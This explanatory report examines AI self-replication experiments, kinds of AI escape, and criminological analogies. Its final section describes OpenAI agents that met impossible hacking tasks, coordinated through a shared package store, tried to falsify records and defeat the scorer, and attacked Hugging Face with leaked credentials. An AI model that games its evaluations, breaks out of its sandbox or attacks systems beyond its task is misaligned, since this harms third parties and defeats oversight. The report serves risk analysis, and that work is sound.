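The obstacles at this step are the usual ones in installing complicated software, such as a missing component, conflicting versions or a full disk. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems, each a language model in the same simple harness. Each system had ten tries at making a separate, running copy of itself on another machine. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The two best, with models from Alibaba and the French company Mistral, succeeded in seven tries out of ten. A system whose model had only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

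The setup made several steps easy. The agent's instructions included the passkey and where to request the second machine, which came with a suitable chip. The agent's own folder held the model's weights and a script for starting it. The agent still had to explore the folder, move everything to the second machine, install whatever was missing (the researchers had deliberately left some packages off the list of requirements) and start two programs.

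Pan and colleagues then labelled each obstacle the agents met. An agent could choose an unsuitable command, fail to prepare the machine for the right one, or use the right one incorrectly. These are all variants of known problems with solutions in manuals and forums. A Llama model from Meta got past around 90% of the obstacles. In one run, a Mistral model did not know how to start its own model server. It guessed, read the error message, fixed one fault, guessed again, searched its files to see why it was wrong, and eventually succeeded. This looks like problem-solving, but the model was only working out where a file was.

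In harsher tests, the researchers removed the standard package installer, had other programs occupy the network ports the agent needed, or left too little disk space. One system installed the missing tools, shut down the programs using those ports, and deleted files on the target machine to free up space.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested at Anthropic whether a model could spread to cheap, unusual devices such as off-brand TV boxes. Ordinary malware fails on a machine its author did not plan for, but a model can read the error messages and try something else. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got another small model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. Passing troubleshooting notes to each new generation saved it some of the work and raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84%, according to Wallstreetcn's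 *Claude团队又搞事*.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, managed the whole sequence. It spread to all eight machines in a test network in four of five runs, and to seven in the other. The network's setup made this easier. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) adds that the machines had an open port that required no password and that the first one had the program already installed.

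Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their usual rate. But these models would run poorly on cheap devices. A model with 26 billion parameters, spread across 15 TV boxes costing $55 each, produced 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. It would take 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy. Two million such boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, the data-centre chips of a few years ago. Such a replicator would be hard to switch off because it has no central point to attack, but it would respond slowly.

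In these runs, GLM-5.2 installed a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. The Claude and GPT agents in Air and colleagues' tests also installed a different model, Qwen, because only the developers have the weights for Claude and GPT. The best results in this field therefore come from strong agents installing weaker ones. If the weaker model has to continue alone, it will be worse than the agent that installed it at whatever improvising the next machine requires.

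### Staying in place

Researchers have tested the last step least. Pan and colleagues ran one trial in which they told a system to prevent its own process from being killed. The system set up a standard background service, which restarted the process when the researchers killed it. Ordinary web servers recover from crashes the same way. An administrator who understood what was happening would also remove the service, which nobody in the experiment tried.

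*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, describes a newer scenario in which agents have to keep a service running while an automated process periodically shuts parts of it down. This is harder, but the process runs on a schedule and doesn't adapt to what the agents do.

The worm experiments also leave out the opponent. Guan and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to have their worm hide its tracks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats their result as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden, which seems right. It also notes that defenders can still stop such a worm by dividing up networks, cancelling stolen logins, isolating infected machines and fixing the flaws it exploits.

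The agent's main advantage is time. A copy in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. In that time an agent could make hundreds of copies in a row, if it had enough suitable machines. None of these experiments included defenders taking down many copies at once, so they don't show whether speed would still help then.

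### Did the evaluators test the same thing?

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models on tasks related to replication, and OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini. Both companies reported that the models completed only a few of the main tasks, mostly because of weak planning, problem-solving, creativity and persistence. Pan and colleagues argue that even weaker systems had enough of all four, and that the companies had failed to draw out what their models could do. In their view, AI had already crossed what many scientists and governments consider a red line.

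Pan and colleagues describe their protocol as the same as the earlier one, and the steps have the same names. But "passing the authentication" meant signing in to Google's cloud in DeepMind's test and managing a Bitcoin wallet in OpenAI's. In the Fudan experiment it meant sending a supplied passkey to a login service that the researchers had written in 189 lines of code. The Fudan test was harder in other ways, so neither test seems to be simply an easier version of the other. The Fudan agent had to copy its own model and harness, not just install someone else's, and had to complete the whole process in one go.

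Scoring differed too. The figure of 11 out of 32 counts any system that succeeded at least once in ten tries, and someone who expected an agent to be reliable would call the same record mostly failure.

The point about drawing out a model's abilities is a good one. Neither company had published enough about its harness for outsiders to repeat the tests, and Air and colleagues' results show how much depends on such details. GPT-5, released long after o1, logged in to the target server in 45 of 47 runs but produced no working copies. A much older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters produced working copies in seven of ten runs in the Fudan setup. This doesn't suggest that the older model plans better, because the tasks were different and GPT-5 had to copy a far larger model.

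Both sides were partly right. Models have been able to copy themselves to a machine they already have access to since about mid-2024, when the earliest of Pan and colleagues' successful models came out. This takes persistence and debugging, and models turned out to be good enough at both. The earlier evaluators were looking for an agent that could carry out the whole scenario, including the parts that involve money and accounts in the outside world, and the evidence that agents can do this is still thin. In 2026, agents also became able to break into undefended machines and repeat the process. No experiment has tested a good agent against real identity checks and then against a defender who responds.

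### Which kinds of escape have happened?

In October 2026 Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI risk, distinguished four things that people tend to call escape. An agent breaks in when it gets into someone else's system, and breaks out when it leaves the environment its developers meant it to stay in. Full escape means it keeps running somewhere its developers cannot reach. In insider infiltration, it stays and gains a foothold inside the organisation that runs it.

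Anthropic found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that the test environment was connected by mistake, so they didn't have to break out first. OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026, using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then attacking Hugging Face.

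The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from that summer at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) set out the scale for the institute six months earlier. It runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. The scale's indicators include unauthorised acquisition of resources and attempts to avoid shutdown.

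No one has publicly reported a full escape. The idea barely applies to models with published weights, since anybody can start a copy that the developer cannot reach. But no one has reported a copy that then covered its own costs or stole what it needed for months while people tried to remove it.

The evidence on insider infiltration is mostly about what agents could do. In a report covering February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards models for solving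 problems by whatever means they can find. An agent could have this motive without wanting to be free, because more computing power would let it solve more problems.

An insider AI would not need to open a bank account, pass an identity check or find suitable chips. The weights are already there and the software already runs, so most of the steps in the table don't apply. The AI would still have to stay in place despite staff who know the systems better than any hosting company knows its customers, and METR found the agents weak at this step.

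## How much do human offenders rely on routine methods?

Like an escaped AI, criminals have to get money, hide and keep operating after they are noticed, and researchers have studied for decades how they do it. If most criminals manage with familiar methods, an AI might too, and its limited ability to adapt would then be a poor safeguard.

The routine activity approach, one of the best-known theories of crime, gives the offender's ingenuity no role. In 1979 the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson argued that a crime needs only three things in the same place at the same time: someone willing to commit it, a suitable target, and nobody around who could prevent it. They used this to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War while most people were getting richer. More women went out to work, so more homes stood empty during the day, and those homes contained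 more light, valuable goods. Burglary could therefore increase without burglars getting any cleverer. The routines in the theory's name are mostly those of the victims.

### Crimes as scripts

Derek Cornish's 1994 paper *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* applied the idea of a script, borrowed from cognitive science, to crime. A script is a stored sequence of actions that people can follow without working out each step, such as waiting for a table, ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. Cornish described a crime as a series of scenes, each of which makes the next possible. With practice, the steps merge into a procedure that the offender can carry out without much thought, which is one reason crimes often look more impulsive than they are.

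His main example is "ringing", which means stealing a car and disguising it for resale. It has five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If a gang knows two ways of doing each, it has $2^5 = 32$ possible routes, though not all of them would work. Offenders settle on a few proven routes and may turn to others when circumstances change. If the police block one of the two ways of disguising a car, 16 routes remain, but if they block both, none remain. Knowing a few practised alternatives therefore helps offenders a lot when defenders block one method at a time, but doesn't help when a defender can block every method for a single scene.

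Cornish thought of scripts as flexible. Diners have waiters to help them through the restaurant script, but offenders work among people who would stop them if they could, so an experienced offender needs ready responses to common problems. He notes that scripts may develop mainly as offenders overcome obstacles. Offenders often borrow the new methods from other crimes. Joyriders in Britain began burning the cars they had stolen, perhaps copying armed robbers who did it to destroy evidence. In 1993 a group of joyriders in a Range Rover used a radio scanner to find police vehicles and ram them. Cornish thought they had probably bought the scanner to avoid the police during other crimes. Their tactic was a new and dangerous combination of familiar elements.

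Cornish proposed crime scripts as a tool for prevention and did not count how often offenders depart from them. Almost any crime looks orderly once someone writes it out as a list of steps. A script can show that routine methods would have been enough, but showing that the offenders used nothing else requires other evidence.

### A ransomware attack, scene by scene

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then sell the key. The attack fits into six scenes:

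| Scene | What the attackers did | How standard it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation | Used ransomware from DarkSide, a group that supplied it to partners for a share of the takings | Several groups ran the same kind of business |
| Entry | Logged in on 29 April through an old remote-access account that asked only for a password | Very common |
| Theft | Copied about 100 gigabytes of data in two hours on 6 May | Common by 2021, but rare before late 2019 |
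| Extortion | Encrypted files and left a ransom note | The core of every ransomware attack |
| Payment | Took 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million | Usual |
| Laundering | Moved the money through a series of bitcoin addresses | Usual, and here it mostly failed, because the FBI seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin |

Investigators could not establish how the Colonial attackers got the password. It turned up in a batch of leaked passwords, so the employee may have also used it on another site. The attackers did not need to do anything clever to get it, though whoever first obtained it may have.

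Investigators also found no sign that the attackers had reached the systems that run the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, in case the ransomware spread, and restarted it five days later. Meanwhile drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. Most of the harm came from how the company and the public reacted to a fairly ordinary crime.

The threat to publish stolen data was a recent addition to the script. Ransomware groups began stealing data as well as encrypting it because companies had learned to restore their files from backups instead of paying. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, count this tactic, along with the switch from individual victims to companies, as the main novelty in cybercrime in recent years. They describe it as a change in how criminals organise an existing type of crime, with little that is technically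 new. One gang made the tactic famous in late 2019, others copied it within months, and it was a standard step by the time of the Colonial attack.

DarkSide's response to the attention was fairly standard too. About a week after the attack, it told its partners that it had lost access to its servers and was closing. By that summer, a group called BlackMatter was using very similar software.

### How much of cybercrime is ordinary?

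Colonial is only one case, and it is hard to tell from official statements how typical it was. Collier and Clayton point out that nearly everyone involved in a cybercrime has a reason to call it sophisticated. A company looks less negligent if it lost its customers' data to a highly skilled attacker, the police can explain why they haven't caught anyone, and security firms can sell more products. When attackers broke into the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company blamed "very smart" criminals. The attackers included several teenagers, and the method they used had been around since before those teenagers were born.

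In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a website that imitated a gift voucher seller's and bought Google adverts so that it appeared above the real site. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. The police traced him after customers complained, and found details of 12,000 credit cards and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. By the time of his trial his cryptocurrency was worth more than £2 million. Collier and Clayton consider the fraud run-of-the-mill, though both the police and the judge called it sophisticated. Copying a website is easy, opening many accounts to avoid notice is a standard tactic, and he made the common mistake of leaving his records unencrypted.

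They accept that brilliant attacks happen, and cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, as one example. But they think very few people have the skill, resources and support to invent methods like that. Once someone understands a flaw, others can automate the attack and pass it on to people who don't understand it. They rely on well-chosen cases and a survey of the different jobs in cybercrime, so they don't give a percentage of attacks that contain something new. Their evidence does suggest that official accounts usually overstate how novel attacks are.

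Much of the daily work of cybercrime is dull. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee, and drew on posts from an archive of cybercrime forums. The operators spent most of their time on upkeep, such as renting servers, moving to new ones when a hosting company banned them, and dealing with customer complaints.

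This work does include evading opponents. One operator took payments through a set of PayPal accounts, each linked to a gift card he could buy in a supermarket. PayPal tended to restrict accounts that received a lot of money, so a program tracked the totals and sent each payment to an account that had received less. Operators often had little idea why such tricks worked. They tried things, kept whatever seemed to help, and taught it to each other as rules of thumb, which Collier and colleagues compare to folk wisdom.

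The booter operators are some of the best evidence that people don't need strong general reasoning to evade those trying to stop them. PayPal, hosting companies and the police all acted against these services, yet some operators kept going for months with very little understanding of the systems they used. But customers complained of long outages, many small services soon disappeared, and others survived by reselling the capacity of a few large ones. Boredom often ended an operator's career. According to *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the research on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, people leave cybercrime through burnout much more often than through the justice system.

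### Known flaws and AI-assisted attacks

Attackers exploit few of the software flaws that become public. By the end of 2025 they had exploited about 1% of the flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), a security company that tracks such attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) extends VulnCheck's count to the first half of 2026, when the company learned of 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The figure was 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months, partly because of AI, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by only 10%. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance, and attackers had exploited 14 of them.

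These shares will rise somewhat, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public, and VulnCheck can count only attacks that someone has noticed. We would expect a low share if attackers mostly reuse a few reliable methods. But many flaws are not worth attacking, and even a very inventive criminal would leave those alone.

The same data contain evidence of inventiveness. In the first half of 2026, 23% of the exploited flaws were already under attack on or before the day of publication. Ransomware groups look even more inventive. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws these groups used came to light because somebody was already exploiting them, and about a third still had no public or commercial attack code in January 2026. So some criminals either find new flaws or buy them from people who do. However, these figures count flaws rather than attacks. A flaw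 that one group used on a single company counts as much as one that dozens of groups used on thousands, and a break-in with a leaked password, like the one at Colonial, does not count at all.

AI has so far made this pattern faster and cheaper. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents had no tools a typical attacker would lack. Earlier that month its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us"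 but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

This may be changing. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation. The agency's November finding was about what criminals were doing with cheap models, so it is not a good guide to what the strongest models could do.

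In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude in espionage attacks on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attacks relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools and used very little custom malware. The attackers' innovation was to connect these tools to a model that could run them faster than any human team could.

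Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have since improved a great deal, and routine methods were already enough to break into some well-defended organisations. The case is much weaker evidence about escape, because people chose the targets, set up the accounts and fixed the AI's mistakes. People were also behind the attacks that the NCSC described.

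### What do offenders do when someone blocks them?

Colombian drug traffickers have faced far more determined opponents than booter operators have. In the 1980s and early 1990s, around ten large organisations supplied about 60% of the cocaine reaching American and European markets. The Colombian police, with American help, then captured or killed most of the organisations' leaders. Yet US estimates of Colombian cocaine production rose from 35 tonnes in 1987 to 165 tonnes in 1998, even though the authorities were destroying more coca than ever.

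In *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, Kenney explains this through organisational learning. A trafficking group notices that something has not gone as expected, looks for the reason and tries something else. If the change works, it becomes part of the group's routines and can outlast the people who thought of it. Hundreds of small groups, many with only ten to fifteen members, replaced the big organisations, and a good number of their members brought experience from the old ones. The traffickers had also moved into heroin before the police broke up the Cali organisation.

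Coca growing was moving into Colombia from Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s, which would have raised output anyway, so rising production doesn't prove that traffickers learned well. But the groups clearly changed their methods in response to the police, so an offender who faces a persistent opponent seems to need more than a fixed script. The learning Kenney describes is mostly trial and error by many people over many years. An AI with weak fluid intelligence might manage something similar if it could make enough attempts and remember the results.

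Terrorists have even stronger reasons to find new methods, since governments spend heavily on blocking the old ones. Still, Dolnik (2016), in *Terrorist Innovation*, found that they never use completely new technologies, but copy and adapt existing ones. He found this even though he counted improving an existing capability as innovation. Some groups innovate much more than others, and Dolnik (2007), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, compared several to find out why. One was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Aum had plenty of money, trained chemists, its own factory and a leader obsessed with such weapons. Its members carried impure sarin in plastic bags, which they pierced with sharpened umbrella tips. They killed more than a dozen people and injured many more, but many attacks with ordinary explosives have been deadlier.

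Research on terrorists' use of drones suggests a similar pattern. In a model described in Small Wars Journal (2026), a group's goals, leadership, ideology and technical skill all affect whether it innovates, and groups often copy tactics that have worked elsewhere. Money, territory and drones that anyone can buy make it easier to experiment. A group on the run with none of these is much more likely to keep using familiar methods.

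When someone puts in better locks or street lighting, offenders might move to another place or time, pick different targets, change their method or turn to another type of crime. Criminologists call this displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations that could have shown it, although critics of crime prevention often assume that it always happens. In 27% of the observations, crime also fell beyond what the project had targeted. In the 13 studies that allowed the comparison, any displacement to other places was usually smaller than the project's reduction in crime.

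These percentages do not show what share of offenders adapted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and it recommends treating the rates as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displaced crime nearby, so they would miss a burglar who had taken up online fraud. Even so, many blocked offenders seem to give up, at least for a while.

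Many people offend because an easy opportunity comes up, and stop when it is no longer easy, though they might well have found another way if they had wanted to badly enough. An agent whose training has rewarded it for completing tasks may keep trying as long as it has any options left. The displacement research is therefore probably better evidence about human motivation than about the limits of routine methods, and it doesn't show that a blocked AI would also give up.

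### How well does the comparison fit an AI?

Human offenders can run errands in person and use their own identities, which an AI can't. The booter operator could buy gift cards in a supermarket and withdraw money at a cash machine, and the Lincolnshire schoolboy had a bank card and a home address. An escaped AI would have to hire or deceive people for such errands, or steal somebody's identity. Criminal markets make this easier than it used to be, because they sell stolen accounts, and hosting from providers that tolerate abuse, to customers with no technical skill. The sellers also have good reason not to ask who is buying, though many people in these markets are scammers. Overall, this difference hinders an AI, but less so if it can steal the computing power it needs and never has to handle money.

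Boredom, by contrast, should hold back human offenders more than AI. Booter services were short of competent people willing to look after their servers, and a service could quickly lose its customers when one of those people left. A model can check servers and open accounts all night without losing interest. If tedium is one of the main limits on cybercrime, as Collier and colleagues' interviews suggest, AI removes that limit. A model has also read about far more kinds of crime than any one offender has. Joyriders had to come across the robbers' habit of burning cars before they could copy it, whereas a model may know most published methods from the start. That should make it easier for the model to find new combinations, provided it recognises when one would help.

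A hosting company can delete a copy of an AI in seconds without a trial, which is much easier than arresting someone. But prison takes an offender out of action and frightens others, while deleting one copy doesn't stop or frighten the rest. Colombian trafficking survived the loss of its leaders because thousands of other people knew the trade and wanted the money. An AI would need its copies to carry on in the same way. Since copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, they might be easier to catch together than hundreds of separate gangs.

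The most important difference may be how much attention an escaped AI would get. The schoolboy stole small sums from many people, and the police found him only after complaints about one of his frauds. Most routine crime succeeds because no one looks very hard for any particular offender. An escaped AI could benefit from this while people mistook it for an ordinary criminal, and it would be hard to pick out among the thousands of AI-assisted attacks in late 2026. Once people recognised it, it would probably face something closer to the hunt for the Medellín cartel leader Pablo Escobar. He had enormous wealth, hundreds of loyal helpers and years of practice at evading the police, but they killed him in 1993, about sixteen months after he escaped from prison.

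Routine crime has never ended a government's control of its country. One of the closest cases was in Costa Rica in 2022, when the ransomware group Conti crippled the tax and customs systems for weeks and the president declared a national emergency. The government refused to pay and eventually restored its systems. On Stix and colleagues' scale, that looks like a bounded loss of control at worst.

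Criminals may not want more than that. They live off working banks and businesses, and they try not to provoke the authorities. One drug market that Collier and colleagues studied banned fentanyl, and a booter service banned attacks on schools. An AI might not hold back in the same way, so the lack of a precedent is only weak evidence that routine methods could not do more harm. Some groups have set out to take over a state and succeeded, but they needed far more than routine methods. The Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021, had tens of thousands of fighters, territory of their own, and twenty years to learn how their enemies fought.

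## What did OpenAI's agents do when their tasks were impossible?

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents a series of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. Many human offenders give up when someone blocks them. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone instead found each other, shared what they knew and attacked Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. This is the best-documented case so far of agents meeting obstacles that nobody had planned.

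### Exercises without a solution

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and in the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent gets a faulty program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to use the flaw to run its own code where it shouldn't be able to, and bring back a secret piece of text called a flag. To pass in the published version of the test, it must also have used the specified flaw and not an easier one it happened to find. Another AI agent checks this by reading the record of the attempt.

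Some flaws can crash a program but can't be used to take control of it, and experts often struggle to tell which flaws these are. Wang and colleagues did not have a worked solution for every task, and they warned that some tasks might be impossible. They saw an advantage in not having every solution, because a solution that nobody has written can't leak into a model's training data.

It is unclear how many tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators put the share at 30–40%. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that for 198 of the tasks (22%), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could probably pass an "impossible"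 task by getting in through some other flaw.

Agents were already doing this before July. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the specified one. Usually the agent came across a better flaw while studying the specified one. In a few cases, it decided the specified flaw was useless and searched the program for a different way in.

Adaptability cannot help an agent complete an impossible task, so the sensible response is to report that the task is broken and stop. OpenAI's agents rarely did this. OpenAI has since begun training its models to recognise broken tasks and to ask for clarification or stop.

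### From a request for help to an attack

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service, a package store called Artifactory, from which agents could install software. OpenAI began launching the agents on 7 July. Some had enough computing time to run for days.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the faulty program discarded the data the agent needed to access. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package store and found that it could leave text there, so it posted a request for ideas. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents had started a different message board in the same store about five hours earlier. The new board quickly became far more popular.

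Within an hour of the first post, an agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information about the test, and another later confirmed it. They could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check of how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent that had seen its calculated flag considered itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the evidence in its records and fail it. OpenAI had never installed that check, but the agents spent most of the following days trying to get past it.

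On the morning of 9 July, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The assignments covered three broad projects:

- Replace the program under attack with a version that the agents could break into.
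- Alter the records, so that a calculated flag would look as if an agent had earned it.
- Interfere with the scoring itself.

The same day, agents got a more convenient route to the internet by taking over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

The agents became interested in Hugging Face when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked the board whether anyone had login details. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left publicly exposed, and posted them.

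Early on 11 July, the agent that found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI found that they also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

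Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some did not realise they had been locked out. One thought its errors meant the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

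Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI's agents were still active on OpenAI's own computers. They forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July and gained full control of a group of research machines on 19 July. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two incidents on 20 July.

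### How many took part, and why?

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

That last figure shows what agents did after spending hours among others that were already cheating, so it does not mean that nine in ten of OpenAI's agents would attack a company. Most of the agents never found the board, and those that did were far from a random sample. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Even among the cheating agents, a few refused, including one that decided the uploads to Hugging Face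 were malicious and kept away.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data, but the research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion. OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do.

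Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. They hoped Hugging Face held the scorer's code or records of earlier runs that would show how it worked. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' attempts. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage. Agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them, and many said in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

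### What could the investigators see?

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them. It gave them a copy of the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

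OpenAI decided what the investigators could study, and it excluded the attack on its own computers after 13 July and how the behaviour had developed in training. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report explains any cut that was important to their conclusions.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators analysed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They found no sign that the model lied to them, but could not rule it out. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's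 analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues also worry that their AI assistants exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were. Most of the evidence about the agents' projects came through those assistants, so any exaggeration could distort judgments of the agents' ingenuity. The evidence on the security flaws is firmer, since Hugging Face and the makers of Artifactory could check those themselves.

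The two accounts also seem to disagree about the agents' attempts to falsify their own records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts they had, about 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were meant mainly to fool the automated scorer, not people.

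### How much of it was new?

The attack combined some very ordinary hacking with work that was much less so:

| What the agents did | What it drew on | How new it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found credentials that users had exposed online | A standard way for human hackers to get in | Practised skill |
| Spread from one Hugging Face server to others | Established methods of intrusion | Practised skill |
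| Took over an OpenAI machine on 19 July | A published attack, which they adjusted to fit | Practised skill |
| Turned a package store into a message board | An ordinary service, used for something else | Recombination |
| Passed data out through a public screenshot service | Several ordinary web tools | Recombination |
| Divided up work among hundreds of agents | Training in teamwork, and human conventions | Recombination |
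| Found unknown flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face's software | The kind of search that hacking tests reward | New flaws, but a familiar kind of problem |
| Tried to work out why their computers kept resetting | Very little | Real novelty |
| Tried to work out how the scorer judged them | The ExploitGym paper and code | Real novelty |

The unknown flaws are the most alarming for a defender, because no one can repair a flaw they don't know about, and agents found several in a few days. But these models are good at finding software flaws, and the agents were in the middle of a hacking test. Although no one had known about these flaws before, finding them was a familiar kind of problem for the agents. An AI that is very good at one kind of search can keep surprising defenders without being good at handling unfamiliar situations in general.

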